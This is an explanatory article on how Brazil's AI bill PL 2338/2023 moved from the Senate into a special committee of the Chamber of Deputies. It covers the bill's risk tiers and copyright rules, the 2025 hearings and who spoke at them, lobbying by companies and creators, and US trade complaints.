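# Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) in the Chamber of Deputies

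## The Senate's text and the committee set up to review it

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *Projeto de Lei*, or "bill") would be Brazil's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies and public bodies, and it ties their duties to the harm an AI system could do. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023, after a committee of jurists had worked for a year on a draft. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it on 17 March 2025 to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. A temporary committee of deputies took it up that May. The committee's rapporteur, the deputy who writes its report on the bill, is Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party (PP). He still held the post on 25 August 2026, during an election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

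### What the Senate passed

The most detailed guide to the text is *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), written for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that helped the jurists with their draft and campaigned for the bill. It analyses the version that a Senate committee approved on 5 December 2024. The full Senate adopted that version five days later with one change of wording, in Article 44, according to the official log of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023).

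Article 13 bans uses of AI that the bill classes as "excessive risk". It prohibits building or using systems that induce people to harm their own or others' health, safety or rights. It also bans software that predicts crime from a person's character or past conduct, systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, and autonomous weapons. Public authorities may not score citizens on their social behaviour to decide who gets services, at least where the scoring is illegitimate or disproportionate. Live facial recognition in public places is also banned, but the exceptions are so wide that police could still use it for much of what they would want. They could use it to find missing persons, catch people in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, recapture fugitives, execute arrest warrants and, with a judge's permission, conduct criminal investigations.

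High-risk systems, the tier below the banned ones, remain legal but are subject to extra duties. Article 14 lists them by use, and Zanatta and Rielli count twelve. They include systems that control water, power or traffic networks, select students, screen job applicants, decide who receives welfare benefits, support medical diagnosis, drive cars on public roads, help judges establish facts or recognise emotions. Several entries are qualified. For instance, a system used in education is high-risk only if it is a determining factor in admission or assessment, so a tool for routine school administration is not high-risk. Article 15 allows regulators to refine this classification and add new uses.

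A company that wants to put AI recruitment software on the market must first carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines the software's risks and benefits for fundamental rights and sets out measures to reduce the harm. The company can choose its own method but must publish the conclusions, apart from trade secrets. An applicant whom the software rejects can then ask for an explanation, contest the result and request a human review (Article 6). However, trade secrets can limit the explanation, and companies need only fulfil these rights as far as the state of the technology allows. Article 5 gives a shorter set of rights to people affected by any AI system, high-risk or not, chiefly to know that they are dealing with a machine, to have their personal data protected and to be free from unlawful discrimination.

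Articles 62 to 66 cover copyright. A developer that trains a model on protected works must publish a summary of what it used and pay the rights holders, who may also refuse the use of their works. Only holders who live in Brazil can receive payment, which they may negotiate collectively. The amount should take the developer's size into account. Universities, libraries, museums and research bodies owe nothing if they obtained the works lawfully, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need.

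The bill creates the SIA, a national system of AI regulation and governance, to enforce these rules. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, would coordinate it, but sector regulators such as the Central Bank and the health agency Anvisa would keep authority over their own fields. The public news agency Agência Brasil described the new system's role as residual in a report republished by Brasil de Fato. The ANPD would have full powers to make rules and impose penalties only in parts of the economy that have no regulator of their own. Regulators could fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation, and could also suspend an AI system.

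### What the Senate's rapporteur gave away

Eduardo Gomes, who steered the bill through the Senate, belongs to the Liberal Party (PL), the main opposition party. He needed votes from both his party and the government, and he also had to satisfy business groups. Senators made the first large concession in mid-2024, when they dropped the idea of a single central AI authority in favour of the SIA. Industry had pressed for a sectoral model.

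*Complementação de Voto*, Gomes's supplementary report of 28 November 2024, set out a second batch of changes. It made companies' preliminary assessment of a system's risk level a good practice instead of a requirement. It exempted research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions. It also removed the scale of a system's use as a reason for classing it as high-risk, on the argument that nearly all AI systems now rely on large volumes of data. Gomes presented the result as friendlier to innovation than the European Union's approach. But he refused to take courtroom systems off the high-risk list merely because a human supervises them, since the human may trust the machine too much, and he rejected amendments that would have stopped regulators from combining penalties.

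Workers lost more than companies did in that round. According to Zanatta and Rielli, Gomes removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments because the National Confederation of Industry asked him to. That leaves a set of guidelines, which the authorities are to write with the Ministry of Labour.

The last bargain was over speech, as opposition senators feared that rules on "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what circulates online, would lead to censorship. On 5 December Gomes deleted that criterion from Article 15, so that a risk to information integrity or to the democratic process no longer counts towards a high-risk classification. He also deleted the draft's Article 31, which would have made developers of generative AI identify and reduce foreseeable risks to rights, the environment and access to information before selling a product.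 An earlier draft had put the algorithms that large platforms use to select and recommend content on the high-risk list. The final list omits them, and a new Article 77 leaves content moderation and recommendation to a separate law.

Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, told Agência Brasil that the deal had removed only a "somewhat confused" provision and left the principle of information integrity intact. André Fernandes, of the campaign group Coalizão Direitos na Rede, called it a further dilution of the bill, though perhaps one with little effect because the principle remained. They may both be right about Article 15. The change to Article 31 is harder to dismiss, because that article placed a duty on developers before release, which a general principle elsewhere in the law does not replace.

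The trade worked. The Senate's committee approved the text without a recorded vote, and so did the full Senate on 10 December, with only four senators registering their opposition. The text that reached the Chamber was therefore already a compromise, with very little room for further concessions.

### Why a special committee

Bills in the Chamber normally go from one permanent committee to the next, and each examines its own subject. PL 2338/2023 affects many subjects, including employment, health, policing, education, culture and data protection. Under Article 34 of the Chamber's rules, when more than three committees would have to judge a bill on its merits, the president of the Chamber can set up a special committee in their place. The special committee examines both the bill's constitutionality and its merits. This saves time, and it also means that a single rapporteur drafts the Chamber's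 position on subjects as different as facial recognition and royalties, instead of several deputies each drafting a part.

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, used this power on 4 April 2025. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) provides for 33 full members, plus one seat that rotates among parties too small to earn their own, and the same number of substitutes. In a second act, dated 29 April, Motta appointed the deputies party leaders had nominated and called them to a first meeting on 20 May.

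That second act filled 30 of the 34 full seats. The PL had six. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party (PT) and União Brasil had four each, and PP, PSD and Republicanos had three each. The PT's ally PCdoB had one, as did Podemos, PDT, PSB, Solidariedade, PSDB and Novo. The left-wing federation PSOL-Rede had not yet filled its seat, and a large multiparty bloc had three left to fill. On these numbers, neither the PT nor the PL is close to a majority, and the centre and centre-right parties together decide what passes.

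### Who controls what

On 20 May the members unanimously elected Luísa Canziani (PSD) to chair the committee. The company Brownpipe, in a summary of the Chamber news agency's report of that day, names the first, second and third vice-chairs as Adriana Ventura (Novo), Reginaldo Lopes (PT) and Gustavo Gayer (PL). The Chamber's own papers are consistent with this list. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025) show Lopes chairing a hearing on 10 September 2025, and *Informação Técnica*, a summary by the Chamber's legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes, describes Gayer opening a regional seminar that November as third vice-chair.

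The chair convenes the meetings and sets the agenda, so she decides when the committee votes. Vice-chairs stand in for her, in order of rank, but have no other special power over the text. The rapporteur writes the opinion (*parecer*) on which the committee votes. In it he can recommend that the Chamber approve the bill as it stands, reject it or amend it, and he can offer a substitute text (*substitutivo*) that replaces the whole bill. Under the rules a committee's chair appoints the rapporteur, but Motta chose Ribeiro, as Congresso em Foco (2025), a news site that covers Congress, reported two weeks before Canziani's election. Ribeiro had recently been rapporteur of Brazil's tax reform.

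Canziani said early on that the committee would not just ratify the Senate's work. On 20 May she also said the debate would not extend to the regulation of digital platforms. This limit matches Article 77 and kept the most heated dispute of the Senate phase out of the committee's debate. But it is only a political commitment by the chair. Motta's act does not restrict the subjects the committee can consider, so a rapporteur could still propose putting recommendation algorithms back on the high-risk list.

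The committee's deadline for its opinion is ten sessions. Article 151 of the Chamber's rules gives priority status to bills from the Senate, and Article 52 allows a committee ten sessions for a priority bill. Brownpipe's summary gives this figure, but Congresso em Foco wrote that special committees generally run for the equivalent of 40 plenary sessions, with extensions possible. The 40-session limit applies to bills on the ordinary track.

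The committee never planned to meet its deadline. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), dated a week after the committee's first meeting, set aside June to September for public hearings alone. If a committee overruns, Article 52 allows the president of the Chamber to send the bill to the plenary, the full house of 513 deputies, without the committee's opinion. Motta, as president, can therefore choose whether to enforce the deadline on Ribeiro.

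Temporary committees lapse when the legislature ends, so the committee can last only until 31 January 2027. If the bill is still pending then, it will survive, because the rules exempt Senate bills from the shelving of unfinished business, but the new Chamber will have to decide again how to handle it.

### From the opinion to a law

Once Ribeiro presents his opinion, members can ask for time to study it, and then the committee votes. A majority of the members must be present, and a majority of those voting decides. If the committee rejects the opinion, another member writes up the position that won. The bill then goes to the plenary, where deputies can propose further amendments and ask for separate votes on single passages. If the plenary declares the bill urgent, it can vote without waiting for the committee, and a rapporteur gives the opinion on the floor.

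Under Article 65 of the Constitution, the Chamber reviews the Senate's text as the second house to consider the bill. If the Chamber approves the text unaltered, the bill goes to the president to sign or veto. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate. If it rejects the text, the bill fails.

At that point, the Senate's rules allow senators only to accept or reject the Chamber's amendments, not to change them or write new provisions. Wherever they reject one, the Senate's wording of December 2024 returns. The same applies if the deputies pass a substitute text, because the Senate treats it as a series of amendments. Senators vote on these separately, article by article if necessary, unless they agree to vote on larger blocks. They could, for example, accept the Chamber's new definitions and reject its new rules on copyright. The final law might then combine the two texts in a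 way that neither house had planned.

The Senate has the last word because it passed Pacheco's bill, which originated there. It archived PL 21/2020, a short bill of general principles by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck that the Chamber had approved in 2021. If the senators had rewritten that bill instead, the Chamber, as the originating house, would have had the last word.

Ribeiro's situation differs from the tax reform, which was a constitutional amendment and could take effect only if both houses approved the same text, so each needed the other. The Chamber can block or delay the AI bill, but none of its changes can become law without the Senate's consent. Ribeiro seems to recognize this. According to Brownpipe, he said at the committee's first meeting that he needed to talk to the Senate, Pacheco, Gomes and the federal government, and that he wanted a text with broad majority support so that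 senators would not alter it afterwards. He added that AI might be a greater challenge than the tax reform.

In June 2026, Motta went further and made agreement with the Senate a condition of moving the bill forward, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. No rule requires this, and the Chamber could vote first and negotiate later, though the Senate might then reject its changes. Prior agreement removes most of that risk, but it gives senators a say over the timetable of a bill that is formally no longer before the Senate.

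## The public hearings and seminars of 2025

The special committee's work plan of 27 May 2025, set out in slides from the Chamber of Deputies, had four phases. The committee would hold public hearings, then seminars around the country from September to November. Ribeiro would finish his opinion by 25 November, and members would debate it and vote by the end of December.

### How evidence reached the committee

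Deputies who wanted to hear a witness filed a written request (*requerimento*) naming a subject and the people or organisations to invite. The committee voted on these requests, and by September their numbering had reached 119. This was too many for separate hearings, so the committee grouped the proposed witnesses into panels by theme, with the stated aim of balanced debate. The hearing of 10 September, for example, combined eight requests from six deputies, including the vice-chairs Ventura and Lopes. According to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript of that day, each witness had ten minutes and each deputy had three minutes for questions.

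The committee also gave witnesses questions to answer. Brasscom's *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), a slide deck from a technology industry association, reproduces the five questions for 10 June, including what legislative strategy Brazil should adopt and which AI systems need regulating. Ferreira's *Proteção dos direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias* (2025) shows that a week later the committee asked how to encourage innovation while protecting fundamental rights. Several later witnesses brought redrafted articles of the bill, although such broad questions invite general answers.

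The Chamber's legislative consultants, permanent staff who advise deputies, then summarised the sessions. The summaries by Carneiro and Fernandes list each speaker's arguments and quote proposed wording article by article, so they are useful to anyone redrafting the bill. They carry a disclaimer that the consultants are responsible for the content and that it does not represent the Chamber's position.

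### Twelve hearings in four months

The first hearing with outside witnesses, on 10 June, covered concepts of AI and models of regulation. The committee discussed fundamental rights on 17 June and 8 July, governance on 6 August and national competitiveness on 12 August. The hearings on 19 and 26 August covered infrastructure, public support and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems), and those on 2 and 9 September covered generative AI and copyright. The last two, on 16 and 30 September, covered AI in public services and critical infrastructure. Under the plan, the hearings were due to end on 9 September.

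The hearing of 10 September, which was added to the original plan, covered information integrity, the subject that had caused much trouble in the Senate. João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policies, advised the deputies to keep disinformation out of the bill and concentrate on deepfakes that are already crimes, such as those used for fraud. He considered the Senate's provisions too weak to deal with them. He wanted to ban tools that make intimate images of people without their consent, and to place some responsibility on AI systems that produce criminal deepfakes of public figures or brands. He argued that a social network's operator may not know that a video is fake, whereas a generative system receives the request to make it.

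### Who got to speak

In *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) of Data Privacy Brasil measured how the committee divided the time at its hearings among sectors. They followed the hearings directly, summarised the statements and, from July, checked their notes against official records. They assigned each speaker to one of four sectors according to the affiliation on the attendance list. They left out the session of 27 May, at which only committee members spoke.

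According to their figures, the private sector made up 33.1% of speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6%, and the technical and scientific community 15%. The table gives their percentages for each hearing.

| Hearing | Theme | Government | Private sector | Civil society | Technical and scientific |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 June | Concepts and regulatory models | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
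| 17 June | Fundamental rights | 28.6 | 42.8 | 28.6 | 0 |
| 8 July | Fundamental rights | 14.3 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 6 August | Governance | 57.1 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 12 August | Competitiveness | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 August | Infrastructure and sandboxes | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 26 August | Infrastructure and sandboxes | 16.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 September | Generative AI and copyright | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
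| 9 September | Generative AI and copyright | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 16 September | Public services and infrastructure | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 30 September | Public services and infrastructure | 42.8 | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 |

The work plan had provided for mixed panels, but some sessions were lopsided. On 12 August two thirds of the speakers represented business associations, including the National Confederation of Industry, and the others came from the industry ministry and the competition authority. Civil society and academics had no speakers that day, although the plan had reserved places for both. On 26 August half the speakers came from the technical and scientific community, but civil society was absent again. It had no speaker at any of the three hearings on competitiveness and infrastructure, while companies or their associations spoke at all eleven sessions in the table.

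The four overall shares add up to only 97.4%. They are plain averages of the session percentages, and the same calculation gives 17.6% for the technical and scientific community, which brings the total to 100%. Rodrigues and colleagues probably left one session out of that community's average by mistake. Counting individual speakers instead changes little, since 24 of the 71 speakers in their session lists, or 34%, came from the private sector.

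How speakers are classified matters more. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers fit two sectors and that they did not test whether groups listed as civil society were independent of companies. They applied unevenly their rule that non-profit associations made up solely of companies count as private. Pró-Música Brasil, which represents record companies, and SNEL, the book publishers' union, are both listed as civil society. Conexis, the telecoms operators' association, is listed as civil society in one table and private in another. Reglab is also listed as civil society, although Ramos (2025), in *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, introduced it to the deputies as a private research centre that assists companies, associations and policymakers. Moving these four speakers to the private sector would raise its share of individual speakers from 34% to 39% and cut civil society's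 from 20% to 14%.

Even a perfect count would not show whose arguments prevailed. Record companies and technology companies, for example, would both be counted as private, but they wanted opposite things on copyright.

The list of speakers is also incomplete. It omits the hearing of 10 September, whose first panel consisted of Brant, the journalists' federation Fenaj and Reporters Without Borders. It names five speakers for 2 September, but *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), a bulletin from the electronics industry association Abinee, lists four other invited witnesses, including Marcos Alves de Souza of the Ministry of Culture. The numbers are therefore reasonably reliable only for large differences between sessions.

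Data Privacy Brasil was itself a participant. Bruno Bioni, one of its directors, testified on 10 June, and in September the organisation sent the committee its proposals, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). The study disclaims any institutional position, and it names the speakers in each category, so readers can check the counts.

### The seminars

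The committee began its seminars on 10 October. It had planned one for each of Brazil's five regions and an international one, with possible guests from the European Union, the United States, China and other countries. At the first seminar, Canziani said the series would look at "success cases" of AI in Brazil, a different purpose from the hearings.

Luizianne Lins, a member of the committee, chaired the seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November and told the audience that the debate would count as a formal contribution to the committee's work. Most speakers came from universities, unions and campaign groups, and IBM was the only technology company on the panel, according to the summary by Carneiro and Fernandes.

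Many of them thought the bill was too weak. Paulo Henrique, of the Ceará bar association, objected that Article 58 would leave protection against job losses to collective bargaining. Júlio Araújo, a linguist at the Federal University of Ceará, criticised the bill's phrase "centrality of the human person" for treating people as an abstraction. He wanted impact assessments to break down their data by race, gender and territory, because an average can hide discrimination against a particular group.

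Several speakers also complained about data centres' water and energy use. André Lucas Fernandes, of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, opposed adding Redata, a special tax regime for data centres, to the bill and asked for auditable measures of environmental damage. These objections came one day before Ribeiro was due to finish his opinion under the work plan.

### A new regulator or a stronger ANPD

The Senate had chosen the ANPD to coordinate a network of regulators, but witnesses reopened the question. Rodrigues and colleagues, who do not name the speakers, report that some wanted a new AI authority because the extra work might overload the ANPD and its powers might overlap with those of other bodies. Others preferred to strengthen the ANPD and the telecoms regulator Anatel, which they considered cheaper and legally safer.

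Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, rejected both options on 16 September. She argued that no central agency could know enough about every sector to regulate them all. She wanted existing regulators to have the final word in their own fields and ministries to set up departments for sectors that have no regulator. Under her proposal, the SIA's members would elect one of their number every two years as a coordinator, who would share good practice but not regulate. Kaufman thought participants in earlier hearings had agreed that sector agencies should lead, and that the text failed to make this explicit.

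At the same hearing, Renan Gaya, of the federal Ministry of Management, also favoured sector agencies, but alongside central regulation. Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, wanted a national reference centre to set protocols and limits. In Fortaleza, Lins called for a competent authority with strong public participation and opposed self-regulation.

Kaufman's point about expertise is good, but her solution creates a conflict of interest. Gaya told the committee that 42 public bodies were already running 117 AI systems. If ministries became regulators, some would write rules for technology that they or their partners use. A central authority with independent powers would avoid much of this, though it would still need help from specialists in health, banking or energy.

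### Regulating models or uses

Jonathan Goudinho of IBM told the same hearing that the law should target the risk of a use rather than the technology. He gave the example of a company that sells access to a large language model, which one customer might use in a shop and another to support medical diagnosis. He argued that the customer controls the final risk, yet Article 25 requires both developers and deployers to assess impact. He wanted developers to supply the information that customers need for a proper assessment. He also objected that duties on general-purpose generative AI apply to free and open models regardless of their purpose.

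Almeida agreed that the bill should focus on how AI is used, since the same facial recognition algorithm can serve a public office or identify military targets. But he also wanted researchers to have access to samples of the data used to train language models, a request that concerns the model itself rather than its use.

In Fortaleza, Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede disagreed with fellow panelist Goudinho, arguing that the central problem lies in how companies design AI and that documentation during development would meet most of the bill's duties. His argument is strong when the fault originates in training, because a hospital that buys a biased model may be unable to find or correct the bias. Goudinho's argument is stronger for harms that depend on where the AI is used, which a developer cannot always foresee.

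Both men expected developers to hand over information, so they were closer than their slogans suggest. They disagreed about how much the law should require of a developer before anyone has chosen a risky use for the model. One idea from the hearings was to write separate rules for the underlying model (the "engine") and the finished system (the "car").

Regulating by use also leads each sector to argue that its own uses are harmless. Marcos Ferrari of Conexis asked the committee to exempt telecoms from the law, arguing that AI which manages a network does not affect fundamental rights. Gaya wanted systems that decide access to essential public services to count as high-risk only if they are highly autonomous and determine the result. He was stricter than the Senate on the preliminary risk assessment, which he proposed making compulsory again, with a simplified method.

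### Paying authors for training or for commercial use

On 2 September, Souza and Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, argued that AI companies should pay creators, but they disagreed about when the duty to pay should arise.

Souza started from Brazil's 1998 copyright law, which generally requires the owner's permission before anyone uses a work. The government's copyright secretariat, the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais (2025), counted at least six breaches of that law for every work used in training without permission, in its *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023*. The bill would replace prior permission with a right to refuse and a right to payment. Souza therefore presented the copyright chapter as a benefit to developers, who would otherwise face many lawsuits. He wanted to prevent creators from waiving payment for training and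 to require a further licence for any commercial use of the output. Collective societies would probably handle most of the money, as they do for music streaming.

In *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, Maranhão doubted that training infringes copyright, arguing that a model extracts patterns from many works and does not exploit the expression of any one of them. He would leave that question to the courts. He also argued that payment for individual works would burden developers with identifying each work and managing consent, even if they never sold a product, and might favour famous artists.

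He proposed two new articles. The first would let developers train AI on literary and artistic works without authorisation, as long as they disclosed where the data came from. The second would require companies whose commercial systems could replace human creative work to pay part of their revenue to collective cultural organisations. Anyone who used AI to infringe a particular author's rights would remain liable.

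Maranhão's scheme would be much easier to run, as nobody would have to trace a payment back to a particular song or novel. But authors would lose the right to refuse, and those whose works trained a model might receive nothing directly. Souza's scheme keeps the link between work and payment but depends on good records of the training data. Both witnesses cited licensing deals between OpenAI and news publishers. Those deals show that direct payment can work for owners of large catalogues, but they are little evidence that it would work for a songwriter with a dozen recordings.

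Later witnesses disagreed more. On 10 September, Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos of Fenaj demanded compulsory payment for AI training and pointed out that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023. Most of that period was before generative AI was widely used, so the figure shows how fragile the profession is rather than how AI has affected it. On 16 September, Kaufman warned that Articles 62 to 66, as written, could mean the death of generative AI in Brazil.

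### What the hearings added to the Senate's debate

Rodrigues and colleagues also looked for themes that the Senate had not discussed or had barely explored. They compared witnesses' ideas with the Senate's final report, so an idea raised in a Senate hearing but missing from the report could still count as new.

They single out three. The first is the role of the states in digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own data and technology, and how state policies should relate to federal ones. Piauí, which has a secretary for AI, presented a local model with a technical committee. The second is shared computing infrastructure, provided through public platforms that start-ups and small companies could use. Brazil could build on existing centres. *Comissão Especial* (Oliveira, 2025), a set of slides from the national scientific computing laboratory, refers to nine public high-performance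 computing centres. The third is a system of digital bioethics committees, modelled on the country's research ethics committees, to review AI in health care independently.

The study's longer list includes a compliance seal for smaller companies, proof of clinical effectiveness before AI is used in health care, and incentives to spread data centres across the regions. It also includes a "safe harbour", which Goudinho had proposed, under which companies that follow international technical standards would be presumed to comply with the law. Some entries refine what the Senate had already passed. For instance, copyright holders could exercise their right to refuse through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should not access.

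## Pressure from companies, creators, campaigners and the United States

Outside the hearings, companies also took their objections to the press and to trade officials in Washington, while creators and campaigners wrote directly to the deputies. From July 2025 the United States was in a trade dispute with Brazil, partly over the treatment of American technology companies. The AI bill was a minor part of that dispute, as most of the American complaints concerned other Brazilian laws and court decisions.

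### What business wanted changed

Business had already won substantial concessions by the time the bill reached the Chamber. Just before the Senate committee's vote in December 2024, Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were resisting the bill. The confederation's clearest success came during the Senate stage, when Gomes dropped the provisions on mass layoffs at its request. André Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede complained to Brasil de Fato that many uses had been removed from the high-risk list and many binding rules had become "good practices".

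By 2026 the remaining objections to the bill included liability, the high-risk category and cost. Priscila Ferreira, a lawyer who specialises in digital law, raised all three on behalf of start-ups in a 26 May column in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). She said Brazil had about 1,400 start-ups with AI as their core technology.

Ferreira wrote that the bill would make the developers and operators of an AI system strictly and jointly liable. A victim would not have to prove fault and could claim the full amount from either company. She cited the software association ABES and ABIACOM, which represents AI and e-commerce businesses, as warning that a small shop using another company's AI tool could be held liable for the mistakes of the company that trained it.

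The worry is reasonable, but it comes mainly from existing law. The Senate's text largely leaves liability to the civil and consumer codes, and consumer law already makes suppliers jointly liable for many defects. To protect the shop, deputies would have to write a new exception and decide whether a customer in Recife should pursue a developer in California instead.

Ferreira's evidence that "high risk" is too broad comes from Europe, whose law also ranks AI systems by risk. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, but in surveys 33% of European start-ups expected their products to fall into that category. She treats the gap as a measure of legal uncertainty. But both figures could be right, because one is a share of all AI systems and the other is a share of start-ups, which may be more likely to work in fields such as health or recruitment.

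She also quoted compliance costs of 50,000 to 500,000 euros for a small or medium-sized European company with a high-risk system. Even the lower figure would matter to a new company, but the range is too wide to help much in predicting what a Brazilian company would pay.

Her argument about fines is weaker. She called the maximum of 50 million reais a "death sentence" for a start-up, because a typical early funding round for a Brazilian AI company in 2024 raised between 10 million and 50 million reais. But the bill limits a company's fine to 2% of its revenue in Brazil. A start-up with revenue of 10 million reais would risk at most 200,000 reais per violation, and only a company with revenue of at least 2.5 billion could face the full 50 million. The regulators' power to suspend an AI system is a greater threat to a start-up with a single product.

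Ferreira asked Congress to amend the bill rather than abandon it. She wanted the bill to divide liability between developers, suppliers and users, create a separate regime for start-ups and small businesses, tighten the technical definitions, and provide a transition period with state support. Much of this resembles what companies requested at the hearings, where IBM wanted developers and deployers to have different duties.

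### Creators and campaigners

On 10 December 2025, exactly a year after the Senate's vote, Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent the deputies an open letter with 49 signatories. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) reproduces the text and the full list. The signatories include digital rights and consumer groups such as Data Privacy Brasil, Article 19 and the consumer institute IDEC; associations of screenwriters, film editors, composers, dubbing artists and journalists; and AnaMid, a digital industry association. The list counts both the coalition and some of its members, so there were somewhat fewer than 49 independent signatories.

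The signatories urgently asked for Ribeiro to publish the text of his opinion and for time to compare it with the Senate's version. If the committee had voted by the end of December, as planned, outsiders would have had at most three weeks to study the text, which they had not yet seen.

They also complained that the committee had included too little of civil society, and asked for representation equal to that of the other sectors, or at least balanced. They said the 10 June hearing, for example, had included one woman, one member of a civil society organisation and no black or indigenous speakers. Data Privacy Brasil's own researchers had counted a third of that day's speakers as civil society, probably because they defined the category more broadly. The August hearings that had no civil society speakers are stronger evidence for the complaint.

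The signatories asked for independent audits of algorithms with civil society taking part, ways to contest automated decisions and have a person review them, and specific rules for AI in criminal investigations and prisons. They cited cases of police detaining black people because of false facial recognition matches. The audits would go well beyond the Senate's text, which lets a company choose how it assesses a high-risk system.

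On copyright, by contrast, the signatories were mostly defending what creators had already won. They wanted fair payment, transparency about the works developers use, and some control for authors. The Senate's text contains all three in some form, so creators mainly needed the Chamber to keep provisions that companies needed it to change.

The letter had no visible effect on publication. In June 2026, six months later, Motta was still describing the text as unfinished, according to Lins. The Chamber also did not hold the quick vote that would have left no time for scrutiny, but there is no evidence that the campaign caused the delay.

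News organisations and journalists continued to press for payment through other channels. On 3 August 2026 Congress's Social Communication Council, which advises on media matters but cannot amend the bill, held a debate on it. One subject was whether journalists and other content producers should be paid for material that AI tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

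### Ribeiro's visits to technology companies

On 27 November 2026 the news site ICL Notícias reported that in the previous 18 months Ribeiro had visited companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft at public expense and had defended more flexible rules for the use of AI (Lourenço, 2026, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*). He had also been rapporteur of Redata, the tax regime for data centres, which was originally estimated to cost the treasury 7.2 billion reais between 2026 and 2028.

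The article is mainly about another bill that would give the competition authority, Cade, more power over large digital platforms. Lourenço reported that unnamed people in the Chamber saw Ribeiro as one of the deputies trying to weaken that bill before a vote planned for 1 December. He was allegedly working with Arthur Lira, a former president of the Chamber from the same party. Erika Hilton, a PSOL deputy, told ICL Notícias that allies of former president Jair Bolsonaro were siding with technology lobbyists on the same bill.

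That bill, PL 4675/2025, could cost the largest companies far more than the AI bill. It would let Cade impose special obligations on companies with revenue above 5 billion reais in Brazil or 50 billion worldwide, with fines of up to 20% of global turnover, according to The Rio Times' *White House Targets Brazil Over Pix, Blusinhas Tax and Social Media* (2026). The AI bill's maximum fine is 50 million reais, which a company the size of Google could absorb without much difficulty.

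Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, linked the bills, accusing the rapporteur of securing tax breaks for technology companies, hollowing out AI regulation and blocking the competition law. He said it was hard not to suspect that the rapporteur was serving the industry's interests. Sleeping Giants Brasil had signed the open letter of December 2025, so Ribeiro was a party to the dispute.

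The visits show that the companies had access to the rapporteur that few of the open letter's signatories could match, but not what the companies asked for or whether he changed the text as a result. Public funding is also mixed evidence, since a deputy owes his hosts less when the Chamber pays for his travel than when they do.

In June 2026 the rapporteur publicly asked Congress to prioritise the data centre incentives, but ruled out putting them in the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). The accusation that he had weakened the AI bill has to be checked separately, by comparing his text with the Senate's and with the companies' requests.

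### What the United States complained about

On 9 July 2025 President Donald Trump wrote to Lula to announce a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. He complained about Bolsonaro's prosecution, Brazilian court orders against American social media companies and a trade relationship he considered unfair. The American consumer group Public Citizen and Data Privacy Brasil identified three grounds for the tariff in *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043* (2025), and the AI bill was not among them.

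Six days later the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The law lets USTR impose tariffs or take other action against foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. USTR can find a practice unreasonable even if it breaks no international agreement. In an announcement from USTR (2025), Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said he was investigating Brazil's "attacks on American social media companies", among other practices.

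The formal notice, USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), covers six areas, including ethanol, corruption and deforestation. On digital issues, USTR objected to a Brazilian Supreme Court decision that made social media companies liable for users' illegal posts and to secret court orders to remove posts and accounts. It also criticised restrictions on sending personal data abroad and the advantages Brazil gives its own electronic payment service, but did not list AI regulation among its complaints.

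USTR's annual report on trade barriers, published on 31 March 2026, has eight pages on Brazil. The Rio Times describes complaints about the payment system Pix, taxes on small parcels, social media regulation and the digital markets bill, but does not mention the AI bill. A news article may leave out minor complaints, so the omission is only modest evidence that USTR ignored the AI bill. The complaint about the digital markets bill is more informative, because it shows that USTR was willing to criticise Brazilian bills before Congress passed them.

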